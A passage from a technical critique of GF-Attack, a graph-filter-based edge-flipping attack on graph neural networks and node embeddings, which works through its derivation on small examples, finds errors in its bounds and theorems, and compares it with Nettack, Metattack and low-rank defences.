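The logarithm is the weak point because it acts on every entry separately, so the eigenvalues of a matrix do not determine those of its entrywise logarithm. Qiu and colleagues set the logarithm aside when they study the spectrum. They call the logarithm the major drawback of NetMF, their own embedding method, because they had no good tools for analysing it. To avoid infinite entries, NetMF also replaces every entry below 1 with 1 before taking the logarithm. On the path, the 0.75 for papers 1 and 3 and the 0 for papers 1 and 4 therefore both become log 1 = 0, which erases the weak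 relation between papers 1 and 3.

For DeepWalk and LINE, the filter formulation also describes the target of training more closely than it describes the vectors a classifier receives. The target is a factorised matrix with a row and a column for every node, which the models have to compress into short vectors, with 32 numbers per node in the experiments of the 2021 version. An edge flip that changes the matrix only in directions the compression discards would have little effect on those vectors.

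### Models that fit only in part

ChebyNet, the relative of GCN with learned filter coefficients, fits the formulation in part. It uses Chebyshev polynomials, a fixed sequence that begins with T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x and T₂(x) = 2x² − 1. One layer, as Kipf and Welling write it, computes

T₀(L̃)XΘ₀ + T₁(L̃)XΘ₁ + … + T_K(L̃)XΘ_K,

where L̃ is the Laplacian rescaled so that its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. An attacker can calculate every T_k(L̃)X from the graph and the features. But each term has its own weight matrix, so training decides how much each one contributes.

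Chang and colleagues replace these matrices with a single Θ and treat the plain sum T₀ + T₁ + … + T_K as the filter. This is exact only if all the weight matrices are equal, and otherwise it can reverse what the filter does. For example, when K = 1 and the largest Laplacian eigenvalue is 2, as on the four-node path, L̃ = −Â. If the two weight matrices are equal, the layer filters with I − Â, a high-pass filter that keeps the differences between neighbours. Its responses on the path are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. If Θ₁ = −Θ₀, the layer filters with I + Â, the smoothing filter from which GCN derives. Learning Θ cannot correct a wrong choice between the two filters, because Θ mixes features and does not change how nodes are mixed.

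The 2021 version uses the GCN formula against every victim model, which for ChebyNet means assuming that training produces a smoothing filter. This assumption is reasonable on citation graphs, where smoothing helps. On Cora, the second-order Chebyshev filter that Kipf and Welling tested scored 81.2%, close to GCN's published 81.5%. The assumption would be poor on a graph whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes.

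Graph attention networks (GATs) fit the graph filter view less well. Each GAT layer calculates a weight for every edge from the features of its two nodes and from learned parameters. The resulting matrix is still a shift matrix, because it has zeros where there are no edges, but the attacker cannot calculate the other entries because he doesn't have the learned parameters.

Adding an edge between papers 1 and 4 on the path gives every paper two neighbours. S̃ then gives each paper's own features and those of each neighbour a weight of one third, regardless of what the papers contain. An attention network might give the new edge almost no weight because the two texts have little in common, or a large weight if it has learned to favour dissimilar pairs.

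Chang and colleagues classify GAT and ChebyNet as models with parameterised filters, but their theory covers only models with fixed filters. Their experiments include ChebyNet but not GAT, so the paper doesn't show how well the attack works against attention-based models.

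## Why a few changed edges can alter an embedding

Flipping a single edge can do serious damage because a graph filter computes each node's row of X̃ mostly from nearby nodes, and most nodes have few neighbours.

### Averages over few neighbours

Suppose a lender's model scores each person in a network by averaging their own value with their neighbours' values, and the lender approves a loan if the score is positive. One person has the value 0.4 and two neighbours with 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a score of 0.3. An attacker then adds an edge to someone with the value −2.0. The score falls to (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 2.0)/4 = −0.275, and the lender refuses the loan. For a person with 50 neighbours, the same edge would lower the score only from 0.3 to about 0.26.

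If a node's own value and those of its d neighbours average m, adding a neighbour with value x changes the average by (x − m)/(d + 2). The change is large when the node has few neighbours and x is far from m.

Because a GCN weights edges by degree, the effect of a new edge also depends on how many neighbours the attached node has. If the target had two neighbours before the attack and the attached node had one, the new edge gets weight 1/√(4 · 3), or about 0.29. If the attached node had 50 neighbours, the weight is only 0.07, so an attacker should prefer to attach nodes with few edges. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, found this pattern when they ran Nettack on a Facebook network and a patent network. Almost all the attached nodes had one or two edges, and none had more than five.

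Because nodes share edges, flipping one edge also affects nodes that the attacker did not touch. A two-layer model averages over neighbours twice. In the lending example, suppose the two neighbours have no other edges and the attached person had none before the attack.

| Person | Own value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.4 | 0.317 | −0.106 |
| Neighbour A | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.038 |
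| Neighbour B | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.013 |
| Attached person | −2.0 | −2.000 | −0.538 |

Neighbours A and B each lost 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the target, although the attacker changed none of their edges. In a real GCN the effect spreads a little further, because the new edge raises the degrees of its two ends, which rescales all their other edges. With two layers, nodes two steps away can get slightly different vectors. In DeepWalk, the new edge changes the relation between any two nodes that a walk within the window can now join through it.

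The same spreading lets an attacker harm a target node by changing only its neighbours' edges. Zhu and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that these indirect changes raise the attacker's objective less than changes to the target's own edges.

### Edges between unlike nodes

In citation graphs, most edges join papers of the same class, a property called homophily. Zhu and colleagues measure it as the share of edges whose two ends have the same class, which is 80% in Cora and Pubmed and 74% in Citeseer. In graphs with the opposite property, heterophily, most edges join nodes of different classes.

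On a homophilous graph, a single edge change can provably help the attacker only if it increases heterophily, either by adding an edge to a node of another class or by deleting an edge to a node of the same class. The proof assumes a two-layer linear model, features that reveal the class up to some noise, and equal degrees around the target. A change that increases heterophily does not always help the attacker, since many edges between nodes of different classes do no harm.

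A simple count may explain why adding an edge usually works better than deleting one. Suppose a node and its neighbours number n in total, with s in the node's own class and u in a rival class. The node's margin is (s − u)/n. Adding an edge to a rival-class node reduces the margin to (s − u − 1)/(n + 1), and deleting an edge to a same-class neighbour reduces it to (s − u − 1)/(n − 1). With s = 3 and u = 1, the margin drops from 0.5 to 0.2 after the addition but only to 0.33 after the deletion. The attacker also has thousands of nodes to choose from when adding an edge, but only a few existing neighbours when deleting one.

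The edges Nettack changes fit this closely. Zhu and colleagues ran it with one edge flip for each of 180 random targets per graph, then examined the effective attacks on nodes that its surrogate GCN had classified correctly. There were 424 such attacks across Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer. All of them increased heterophily, and all but one added an edge. The sample includes only successful flips, so it shows which flips work but not how often an attack succeeds.

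In the Facebook network, which has two classes and 53% homophily, only 50% of the effective flips joined nodes of different classes. In the patent network, which has five classes and 13% homophily, only 65% did. But in both networks, every effective flip joined nodes for which the GCN had predicted different classes. A flip's effect apparently depends on the class that a neighbour's data suggests to the model, even if that class is wrong. This helps an attacker who has the features but no labels.

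The theory allows an exception on strongly heterophilous graphs, where edges between nodes of the same class can be the harmful ones. With five classes and a target that has ten edges, this requires an attached node with at least seven edges and a graph in which fewer than 13% of neighbours share a class. Nettack attached only nodes with few edges, so this exception did not occur.

The number of flipped edges alone predicts little about their effect. Liu and colleagues trained a GCN on graphs altered by a method meant to improve accuracy and on graphs altered by an attack called Viking, with the same share of edges changed in each. Accuracy was far higher with the method meant to improve it, and within a certain range the gap widened as they changed more edges.

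The more recent *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) compares twelve fields of application and still concludes that heterophily and scale "undercut the same models almost everywhere". This is a judgement about the general performance of graph models, not a measurement of attacks.

### Changes in the spectrum

Flipping an edge also changes the graph's spectrum. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, used the singular value decomposition to study how Nettack changes A. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, each multiplied by a singular value. For a symmetric matrix like A, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Components with large singular values describe broad patterns such as dense communities, and those with small ones describe local detail. Researchers number the components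 from the largest value down, so they call those with small values "high-rank". Nettack left the large singular values almost unchanged and mainly altered the small ones.

Entezari and colleagues rebuilt the graph from only its largest components and trained a GCN on this low-rank copy. On Citeseer, Nettack's success rate fell from 98% to 36%.

Their explanation starts from the size of the change. If an attacker adds or removes n edges at one node, the matrix of changes has a largest singular value of √n. They allow Nettack two more changes than the target has neighbours, and fewer than 1% of Citeseer's nodes have more than 20 neighbours, so √n is rarely above 4.7. A low-rank copy of the graph that keeps only components with larger singular values should therefore remove the attack. This is a rule of thumb, because the components of the altered graph are not simply those of the original graph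 plus those of the change.

*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) describes the same pattern for Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's untargeted poisoning attack. Chang and colleagues also consider the finding consistent with GF-Attack, which searches for edge flips that worsen a low-rank approximation of the embeddings.

However, the high-rank pattern may be a by-product of keeping the attack inconspicuous rather than the cause of the damage. Entezari and colleagues modified Nettack to change the large components instead. This attack, LowBlow, misled both the GCN and an embedding method that is low-rank by design, but it visibly altered the degree distribution. When they forced LowBlow to preserve that distribution, it became a high-rank attack again.

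The benefit of the low-rank copy also varies. Zhu and colleagues tested it against Nettack on random targets, with a budget equal to each target's degree. It raised accuracy on the targets from 18.3% to 53.3% on Cora, but only from 20.6% to 28.9% on Citeseer. Without any attack, it lowered accuracy on Citeseer from 72.8% to 59.4%, so the discarded components contain useful information as well as the attack's changes.

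*Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (Lin, Blaser and Wang, 2022) measures the disruption from changed edges by how far the eigenvalues move. Adding the edge 1–4 to the path 1–2–3–4 turns it into a ring and changes the eigenvalues from 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 to 1, 0, 0 and −1, a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. Adding the edge 1–3 instead gives a distance of 0.38. An attacker can calculate these distances without labels, features or queries.

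But eigenvalues don't depend on which node is in which position. If an attacker deletes the edge 3–4 and adds 1–4, the graph becomes the path 4–1–2–3. It has the same eigenvalues as before, so the distance is zero, although paper 4 now receives its information from paper 1 instead of paper 3.

Stability bounds are upper limits on how much a filter's output can change when the graph changes. Lin and colleagues summarise *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) as showing that filters become unstable if the changed edges end at low-degree nodes or gather around a single node. Both conditions follow from the matrices. In Â, a new edge between two nodes that had one neighbour each has weight 0.5 and cuts the weight of their old edges by 29%. Between two nodes with 50 neighbours each, the new edge has weight 0.02 and the old ones lose 1%. Four flips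 at one node change A by a matrix with largest singular value 2, compared with 1 for four flips between separate pairs of nodes. With a budget of one flip, only the condition on degrees matters.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that these bounds describe the worst possible features and can be far too pessimistic about real ones. They calculate the average change instead. Let E be the difference between the filter before and after the attack, and let K be the matrix that contains, for every pair of nodes, the average product of their feature values. The average squared change in a filtered signal x is then exactly

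average of ‖Ex‖² = trace(E K Eᵀ).

Adding the edge 1–4 to the path 1–2–3–4 changes the output of the simplest filter, Â, by an amount that depends on the signal. If a word is equally present in all four papers, with the signal (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the squared change is 0.06. If papers 1 and 2 differ from papers 3 and 4, with the signal (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), it is 0.27. The change is about four times as large in the second case because the new edge joins papers with opposite values, so the effect of heterophily already appears in the filter. The worst signal of the same length gives a squared change of 0.33.

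Zhang and colleagues also used their result to choose flips. These flips changed the embeddings more on average than those chosen by existing methods, and did more harm to node and graph classification. This supports the idea that features and edges together determine which flip is harmful. An attacker who has X can use it to estimate K. The formula is exact only for a linear filter, but they prove an upper bound for a GCN with several layers. Their theory covers evasion but not poisoning because it assumes fixed weights.

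### Damage to the learned weights

Poisoning changes the weights Θ as well as X̃. Chang and colleagues leave the theory of this case to future work, but experiments with Metattack give a rough idea of how large the effect can be.

Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack concentrates its edge flips around the labelled nodes used for training. When it changed 20% of the edges in Cora, the flips among training nodes outnumbered the original edges among them. Zhan and Pei then trained the GCN on the same poisoned graph using the validation nodes, a different set of labelled papers.

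| Share of edges changed | Accuracy, usual training nodes | Accuracy, validation nodes used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues report 83.1% for a GCN on unaltered Cora with training and test sets of the same relative size. Most of the damage was in the weights, because a different training set could not have restored the accuracy if the flips had mainly spoiled the features that reach the test papers.

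This is a case of distribution shift, in which a model learns from data that differ from the data it must later classify. The GCN learned from papers with heavily altered surroundings and then classified papers whose surroundings were mostly intact. Zhan and Pei also tested a random attack that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. Concentrating the changes in and around the training set made little difference when they changed few edges, but raised the misclassification rate by 56% when they changed half of the edges.

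These results are of little use for understanding an attack that flips one edge against a GCN, because one edge changes the neighborhoods of very few training nodes. The target node's own neighborhood probably matters more. This does not apply to DeepWalk and LINE, where every attack works through training.

### Why the best flips are hard to find

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot improve a flip gradually. With a budget of one flip, an attacker can easily score all 2,109 options at a Citeseer target, but with two flips there are about 2.2 million combinations at the target and about 2.5 trillion if both flips can be anywhere in the graph.

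Gradients give a quick estimate of a flip's effect, but they describe the effect of a very small change, and a flip is not small. For a plain average over n values, the gradient predicts that adding a node with value x changes the average m by (x − m)/n, but the true change is (x − m)/(n + 1). In the lending example, it predicts a fall of 0.77 when the actual fall is 0.575. For deletions, the gradient underestimates the change, so ranking flips by gradient favours additions. The error is greatest for nodes with few neighbours, which are also the easiest to attack.

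Metattack simplifies the problem by making one flip at a time and recalculating the gradient after each. Lin and colleagues let every possible flip take a value between 0 and 1 during the search, then draw the actual flips at random according to those values. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set of flips.

### When the true class changes too

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, question whether a changed prediction is always a mistake. If a paper cites two others and an attacker adds four citations to papers in another field, a careful human with the same data might also assign the paper to that field. The usual definition of an adversarial example requires the correct answer to stay the same, but nobody can check this by looking at a graph.

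They therefore generated graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are joined with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, so a node has on average about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other, as in Cora. The features of each class scatter around a centre, and K is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations (not the matrix K above). They used the features and the neighbours' labels to find each node's most likely class before and after adding edges to nodes of the other class.

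| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Most likely class changes after 1 added edge | After 2 | After degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 9.1% |

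The pattern follows from how much evidence an edge provides. A neighbour of a given class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, which adds 1.4 to the log-odds. The features add K²/2 on average. This is 0.5 at K = 1, about a third of what one neighbour adds, and 4.5 at K = 3, about as much as three neighbours add.

The objection is strong against attacks that may flip two more edges than the target has, the limit that Entezari and colleagues describe for Nettack. It is much weaker against attacks that flip one edge, but still applies. In the settings where edges matter, one added edge changed the most likely class of 2% to 14% of nodes. GF-Attack's one-flip losses of 5.6 to 13.3 points are in the same range, so even a better model might not have avoided some of them. The comparison is loose because Gosch and colleagues chose each new neighbour from the other class, whereas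 GF-Attack has no labels and the real graphs have three to seven classes.

A GCN can also keep its prediction for a node after added edges have changed the node's most likely class. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. With K = 0.5 and as many added edges as the target already had, it made up 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness. On the real graph Cora-ML, they added neighbours from another class, choosing those with the most similar features. The median paper with a single citation kept its predicted class after more than ten such additions. A node with few neighbours is therefore not easy to attack unless the attacker also finds neighbours with sufficiently different features.

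The objection also concerns only what the data suggest about a node's class. In the generated graphs, each node receives its class before its edges, so adding an edge later does not change the class. A false citation does not change what a paper is about, and a fraudster who adds a dozen creditworthy friends is no more likely to repay. A lender who approves his loan loses the money even if no model could have predicted better from the altered network.

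## How GF-Attack chooses edges

GF-Attack scores every possible edge flip at the target node and makes the flip with the highest score. The score depends on the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix Â, and the attacker can estimate how a flip changes them without decomposing the matrix again. Chang and colleagues derive the score in several steps, some exact and some approximate, and a few of them fail when checked on the four-node path 1–2–3–4.

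### The part that a low-rank copy misses

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of simple components that add up to it. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the vectors from embedding models can have very low rank, so that a few components reproduce them almost perfectly. They treat this as a mark of good embeddings. They therefore measure the damage to the embeddings by the part of the filtered features that a copy of rank T fails to reproduce:

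L = ‖ h(S′)X − h(S′)_T X ‖²_F.

S′ is the shift matrix of the altered graph, h(S′)_T is the filter with only its T largest eigenvalues kept, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The attacker looks for the altered graph within the budget that maximizes L.

On the path, the filter (Â + I)² has the responses 4, 2.25, 0.25 and 0. If a word occurs only in papers 1 and 3, the filtered signal has a squared length of 15.7. A copy with T = 2 keeps the first two responses and misses only about 0.002 of that 15.7. The loss of the unaltered path is therefore close to zero, and the attacker tries to raise it.

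In the 2021 version, Chang and colleagues argue that training implicitly minimises this loss, L, which gives the attacker a reason to maximise it. But L depends only on the graph and the features, while training a GCN or an SGC changes the weights Θ, so training cannot lower L.

The argument suits DeepWalk and LINE better, because they compress a large matrix into short vectors and lose the part that does not fit. For these models, T should equal the length of the vectors, which was 32 in the 2021 experiments. Chang and colleagues instead set n − T to 128, where n is the number of nodes. Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, so the "low-rank" copy keeps 1,982 components and the loss measures the other 128.

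These 128 components contribute very little to a GCN's output. With two layers, an eigenvalue of −0.9 has a squared response of 0.0001, compared with 16 for the largest eigenvalue. A flip could therefore multiply the loss many times over while hardly changing the classifier's input from these components. Any harm from the flip probably comes mostly through the rest of the spectrum, which the loss leaves out.

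### A bound in place of the loss

Let μ_i be the eigenvalues of the altered filter, from largest to smallest, and v_i its eigenvectors. The loss is then the squared size of the sum of μ_i v_i v_iᵀX over all i > T. Chang and colleagues consider this hard to optimise and maximise an upper bound instead:

( Σ_{i>T} μ_i² ) · ( Σ_{i>T} ‖v_iᵀX‖² ).

The first factor depends on the spectrum. The second, the feature factor, measures how much of the features lies along the discarded eigenvectors.

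The loss is in fact as easy to calculate as the bound. The filter is a symmetric matrix, so its eigenvectors can have length one and be orthogonal to each other. All products between different components then vanish, which leaves

L = Σ_{i>T} μ_i² ‖v_iᵀX‖².

This sum can be computed from the same numbers as the bound. It appears in the 2021 derivation as an intermediate step between the loss and the bound, but Chang and colleagues put an inequality sign in front of it where an equals sign would be correct.

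The bound multiplies each eigenvalue by the feature weights of all the discarded eigenvectors, including those that belong to other eigenvalues. If 128 eigenvalues are equal, the bound is 128 times as large as the loss. The attacker only needs to rank the flips, so a constant factor would not matter, but this factor varies from one flip to another and can change the ranking.

Chang and colleagues try to close this gap with their Theorem 1, which states that the loss and the bound rise and fall together if all the discarded μ_i have the same sign. They prove this by noting that both quantities grow when a single |μ_i| grows. That is true, but flipping an edge changes many eigenvalues at once, increasing some and decreasing others.

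A counterexample needs only two eigenvalues. Suppose their feature weights ‖v_iᵀX‖² are 1 and 0.1, and one flip gives the squared eigenvalues (1, 0) while another gives (0, 2). The losses are 1 and 0.2, so the first flip does more damage. The bounds are 1 × 1.1 = 1.1 and 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, so the attacker chooses the second. The theorem still fails if the eigenvalues are sorted by size. With the weights 0.1 and 1, the squared eigenvalues (1, 0.9) give a loss of 1 and a bound of 2.09, while (2, 0) gives a loss of 0.2 and a bound of 2.2, so the attacker again chooses the less damaging flip.

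### One score for GCN and SGC, another for DeepWalk and LINE

For GCN and SGC the filter is (Â + I)^K, so each eigenvalue λ of Â becomes (λ + 1)^K. With λ′_i for the eigenvalues of the altered matrix, the score of a flip is

Σ_{i>T} (λ′_i + 1)^(2K) · Σ_{i>T} ‖v_iᵀX‖².

For DeepWalk the filter averages the powers of Â up to the window size K, and the score is

Σ_{i>T} ( (1/d_min) · | (1/K) Σ_k λ′_i^k | )² · Σ_{i>T} ‖v_iᵀX‖²,

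where k runs from 1 to K and d_min is the smallest degree in the graph. Setting K = 1 gives the score for LINE.

The second formula is also an approximation. The matrix that DeepWalk factorises has D^(-1/2) on both sides of the filter, which changes the eigenvalues. Qiu and colleagues proved that the changed eigenvalues cannot exceed, in magnitude, those of the filter divided by d_min, and Chang and colleagues use this upper limit as the value. On the path with K = 1 and d_min = 1, the formula uses 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, but the true eigenvalues are about 0.64, 0.39, −0.39 and −0.64. The factor 1/d_min is the same for every flip, so it does not affect the ranking.

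The formula also uses the features X, whereas the filter formulation gives both models a multiple of the identity matrix as input. With that input, every eigenvector has the same feature weight and the bound is exactly n − T times the loss, so replacing the loss with the bound would do no harm. Chang and colleagues lose this advantage by using X instead.

Another problem is that the formula drops the lowest eigenvalues, while the best approximation of a given rank drops those smallest in absolute value. For GCN these are the same eigenvalues, because no response is negative. On the path, the best rank-3 approximation of LINE's filter would drop 0.5 or −0.5, but the formula drops −1.

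### How a flip moves an eigenvalue

Both scores need the eigenvalues of the altered graph. Chang and colleagues consider it far too slow to compute them exactly, which would require decomposing the altered matrix for every candidate. They instead use first-order perturbation theory, which uses the original eigenvalues and eigenvectors to estimate the change.

The method starts from vectors u that satisfy Au = λDu. A flip changes A by ΔA and D by ΔD, and as a result λ changes by Δλ and u by Δu:

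(A + ΔA)(u + Δu) = (λ + Δλ)(D + ΔD)(u + Δu).

Drop every product of two or more changes, and multiply both sides by uᵀ from the left. The terms with Δu cancel because uᵀA = λuᵀD, and the rest gives

Δλ ≈ ( uᵀΔA u − λ uᵀΔD u ) / ( uᵀD u ).

For a flip between nodes a and b, almost all entries of ΔA and ΔD are zero. If the attacker scales u so that uᵀDu = 1, the estimate for adding the edge becomes

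Δλ ≈ 2u_a u_b − λ(u_a² + u_b²),

and for deleting the edge it has the opposite sign. Each estimate takes only a few multiplications, however large the graph is.

Chang and colleagues describe u both as an eigenvector of Â and as a solution of Au = λDu. One vector can generally be both only if all the nodes where it is nonzero have the same degree. Otherwise, dividing each entry of an eigenvector v of Â by the square root of its node's degree gives the solution u = D^(-1/2)v.

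The largest eigenvalue of Â shows why the conversion matters, since it equals 1 whatever edges the graph has. On the path, its converted eigenvector is u = (1, 1, 1, 1), and the formula correctly gives no change when the attacker adds the edge 1–3. With the unconverted eigenvector of Â, (0.41, 0.58, 0.58, 0.41), the formula gives an impossible fall to 0.983. The conversion takes little compute, but the feature factor needs the unconverted vectors, so a program has to keep both sets separate.

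### Scoring two flips on the path

Suppose paper 1 is the target and the GCN score, with K = 2, includes only the smallest eigenvalue, −1. This eigenvalue corresponds to u = (1, −1, 1, −1), for which uᵀDu = 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Adding the edge 1–3 gives uᵀΔAu = 2 · 1 · 1 = 2. The degrees of papers 1 and 3 each rise by one, so uᵀΔDu = 1 + 1 = 2. The estimated eigenvalue is −1 + (2 + 2)/6 = −1/3, and the score is (2/3)⁴ = 0.198. The score leaves out the feature factor, which is the same for both flips.

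Adding the edge 1–4 gives uᵀΔAu = 2 · 1 · (−1) = −2, while uᵀΔDu is again 2. The estimate stays at −1 + (−2 + 2)/6 = −1, and the score is 0. The attacker therefore adds 1–3.

The score is higher here for edges that break a two-group pattern. The path has the eigenvalue −1 because each of its edges joins an odd paper to an even one. For λ = −1, the estimated change from a new edge is (u_a + u_b)², which is large if both ends have large entries of the same sign, meaning they are in the same group. The edge 1–3 joins two odd papers and creates a triangle, which breaks the pattern. The edge 1–4 joins an odd paper to an even one, so the resulting ring still splits into two groups. Deleting an edge changes the estimate by −(u_a + u_b)², so it can never raise an eigenvalue of −1.

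But a flip with a score of 0 may still be harmful, because the score measures only changes in the eigenvalues it counts. Turning the path into a ring changes the weight of every edge at papers 1 and 4, and paper 1 now receives paper 4's features directly.

The estimate for 1–3 is also poor. The true eigenvalue after the flip is −0.729, which gives a score of 0.0054, so the estimated score is about 36 times the true one. First-order theory assumes a small change, but adding a fourth edge to a graph with three is not a small change. Paper 1 goes from one neighbour to two, and the weight of its old edge falls from 0.71 to 0.5. The estimated eigenvalues also come out in the wrong order. The formula moves the second-smallest eigenvalue from −0.5 to −0.625, which is below −1/3, the value the score still treats as the smallest.

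Estimates should be better on a graph with thousands of nodes if each eigenvector is spread over many of them, because every entry is then small. But some eigenvectors may be concentrated on a few nodes with few edges, where flipping an edge can cause errors like those on the path. The formula also predicts the largest changes there, so the highest scores may be among the least reliable.

Counting two eigenvalues instead of one reverses the choice. Suppose the attacker counts the eigenvalues −0.5 and −1, and the only feature is the word that occurs in papers 1 and 3. The feature weights are 0.03 for −0.5 and 0.97 for −1. The table compares the bound that GF-Attack uses with the exact loss.

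| Quantity | Add 1–3 | Add 1–4 | Preferred flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, with estimated eigenvalues and original eigenvectors | 0.217 | 5.06 | 1–4 |
| Exact loss, with the same numbers | 0.192 | 0.145 | 1–3 |
| Bound, with everything recalculated after the flip | 0.050 | 1 | 1–4 |
| Exact loss, with everything recalculated after the flip | 0.033 | 0 | 1–3 |

The flip 1–4 ranks first under the bound because it moves the eigenvalue −0.5 a long way, to an estimated 0.5 and an actual 0. This change barely affects the loss itself, because hardly any of the word's signal lies along that eigenvector. The bound therefore leads to the wrong flip, judged by the loss it replaces, even though the filter's eigenvalues are all non-negative here, as Theorem 1 requires. The crude estimates do not cause this error, since the same flip ranks first with the true values.

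The LINE score reverses the choice in a different way. If the attacker counts only the smallest eigenvalue, LINE's score is λ′², which is 0.11 for 1–3 and 1 for 1–4. As λ′ falls from 0 towards −1, the LINE score grows and the GCN score shrinks, so the two formulas rank all flips in opposite order when the attacker counts a single eigenvalue and it stays negative.

With 128 eigenvalues the orders need not be exact opposites, but the formulas still favor moving the eigenvalues in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues attacked LINE with the LINE formula in 2019 and with the GCN formula in the 2021 version. Both attacks lowered its accuracy much more than random flips did, so the direction in which the eigenvalues move is probably not what harms the model.

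### The algorithm and its cost

The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in both papers, takes the matrices A and X, the target t, the budget β and the settings T and K.

1. Decompose Â into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
2. List every pair of the target and another node as a candidate. If an edge joins them, the flip deletes it, and otherwise the flip adds one.
3. For each candidate, estimate the new eigenvalues with the first-order formula and calculate the score.
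4. Make the β flips with the highest scores.

Restricting the candidates to the target's own edges cuts their number on Citeseer from about 2.2 million to 2,109. Chang and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that distant nodes have less influence on the target. They also cite experiments by Zügner and colleagues and by Bojchevski and Günnemann, in which flips at the target did much more damage than flips elsewhere.

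When the budget β is above one, GF-Attack makes all β flips together without rescoring the remaining candidates after each one, whereas Nettack and Metattack do rescore them. The two best single flips may not make the best pair, because two edges that break the same two-group pattern may achieve little more than one of them would alone.

Step 3 updates the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. In the AAAI paper, the formula contains the eigenvectors of the altered graph, so in principle the feature factor changes with each flip. But Chang and colleagues don't estimate these eigenvectors, and their algorithm doesn't calculate them. The formula in the 2021 version uses the original eigenvectors, which matches the algorithm but means that X cannot affect the ranking.

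An implementation could make the choice of edges depend on the features again by re-sorting the eigenvalues after each estimate, since a flip might then change which eigenvectors enter the sum. Using the exact loss would do this more directly, without extra computation.

Implementations may also treat the features differently from the formula. The scoring function documented in GreatX's *graphwar.attack*, an independent reimplementation, takes x_mean, apparently the average of each node's features, in place of X. If so, the function would treat two papers with the same number of dictionary words alike, even if they shared no words.

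The decomposition in step 1 takes the most computation. The time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes, but the attacker needs to do it only once for all targets. Because the score uses 128 eigenvalues, the attacker also needs only 128 eigenvectors. A full set for Pubmed's 19,717 nodes would take about 3 GB at eight bytes per number. Scoring takes little computation by comparison. On Citeseer, 2,109 candidates with 128 eigenvalues each require about 270,000 estimates per target.

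Chang and colleagues measured the average time to process one Citeseer node over ten runs.

| Method | Seconds per node |
|---|---|
| Random flip | 0.19 |
| GF-Attack | 12.78 |
| Flip chosen by node degree | 42.21 |
| Attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann | 146.58 |
| RL-S2V | 222.80 |

GF-Attack was about 11 times as fast as the attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann and 17 times as fast as RL-S2V. Chang and colleagues write that it is slower than both simple methods, but by their figures it was more than three times as fast as choosing by degree. The time for choosing by degree is odd, because adding up degrees should take almost no time. The comparison probably depends heavily on how well each method was programmed. It is unclear whether the 12.78 seconds include the decomposition. If they do, the time per node would fall sharply for an attacker with many targets.

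### Choosing K without knowing the victim

According to Theorem 2 of Chang and colleagues, an attacker who does not know the victim's number of layers can choose a large K. If every counted eigenvalue λ′ stays below zero, λ′ + 1 lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. An eigenvalue of −1/3 contributes 0.444 to the score for K = 1, 0.198 for K = 2 and 0.017 for K = 5. The score for K = 5 is therefore a lower bound on the scores for one to four layers.

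The guarantee is weak when the limit is far below the actual score, as when the limit is 0.017 and the score is 0.198. Maximising the limit can also lead to a different edge. Suppose one flip leaves two counted eigenvalues at −0.5 and −0.5, and another leaves them at −0.45 and −0.9. For K = 2 the scores are 0.125 and 0.092, so the first flip ranks higher. For K = 5 they are 0.0020 and 0.0025, so the second ranks higher. As K grows, the ranking depends almost entirely on the highest of the counted eigenvalues.

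In Chang and colleagues' experiments on Citeseer, the score with K = 5 did best in most cases, which they regard as consistent with the theorem. But the theorem does not explain why K = 5 should beat K = 2 against a two-layer model.

DeepWalk is harder because the powers of a negative eigenvalue alternate in sign. The smallest eigenvalue in Cora's largest component is −0.971, and the average of its powers has an absolute value of 0.971 for a window size K of one, 0.014 for two and 0.315 for three. The square of this average is about 500 times as large for a window of three as for two, so a larger K does not always give a smaller score.

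Chang and colleagues therefore add a condition in their Theorem 4. Let f(K) be the part of the DeepWalk score that depends on K, namely the sum of the squared averages over the counted eigenvalues. The score for K is a lower limit on the scores for smaller windows if

K ≥ √( (n − T) / min f ) · 1 / (1 + λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue other than −1. In the proof, min f is the smallest value of f over all windows from 1 to K. With this definition no K can satisfy the condition. The proof shows that f(K) is strictly below (n − T) / (K²(1 + λ_min)²), and the condition requires min f to be at least that large. So f(K) would have to be smaller than a minimum that includes f(K).

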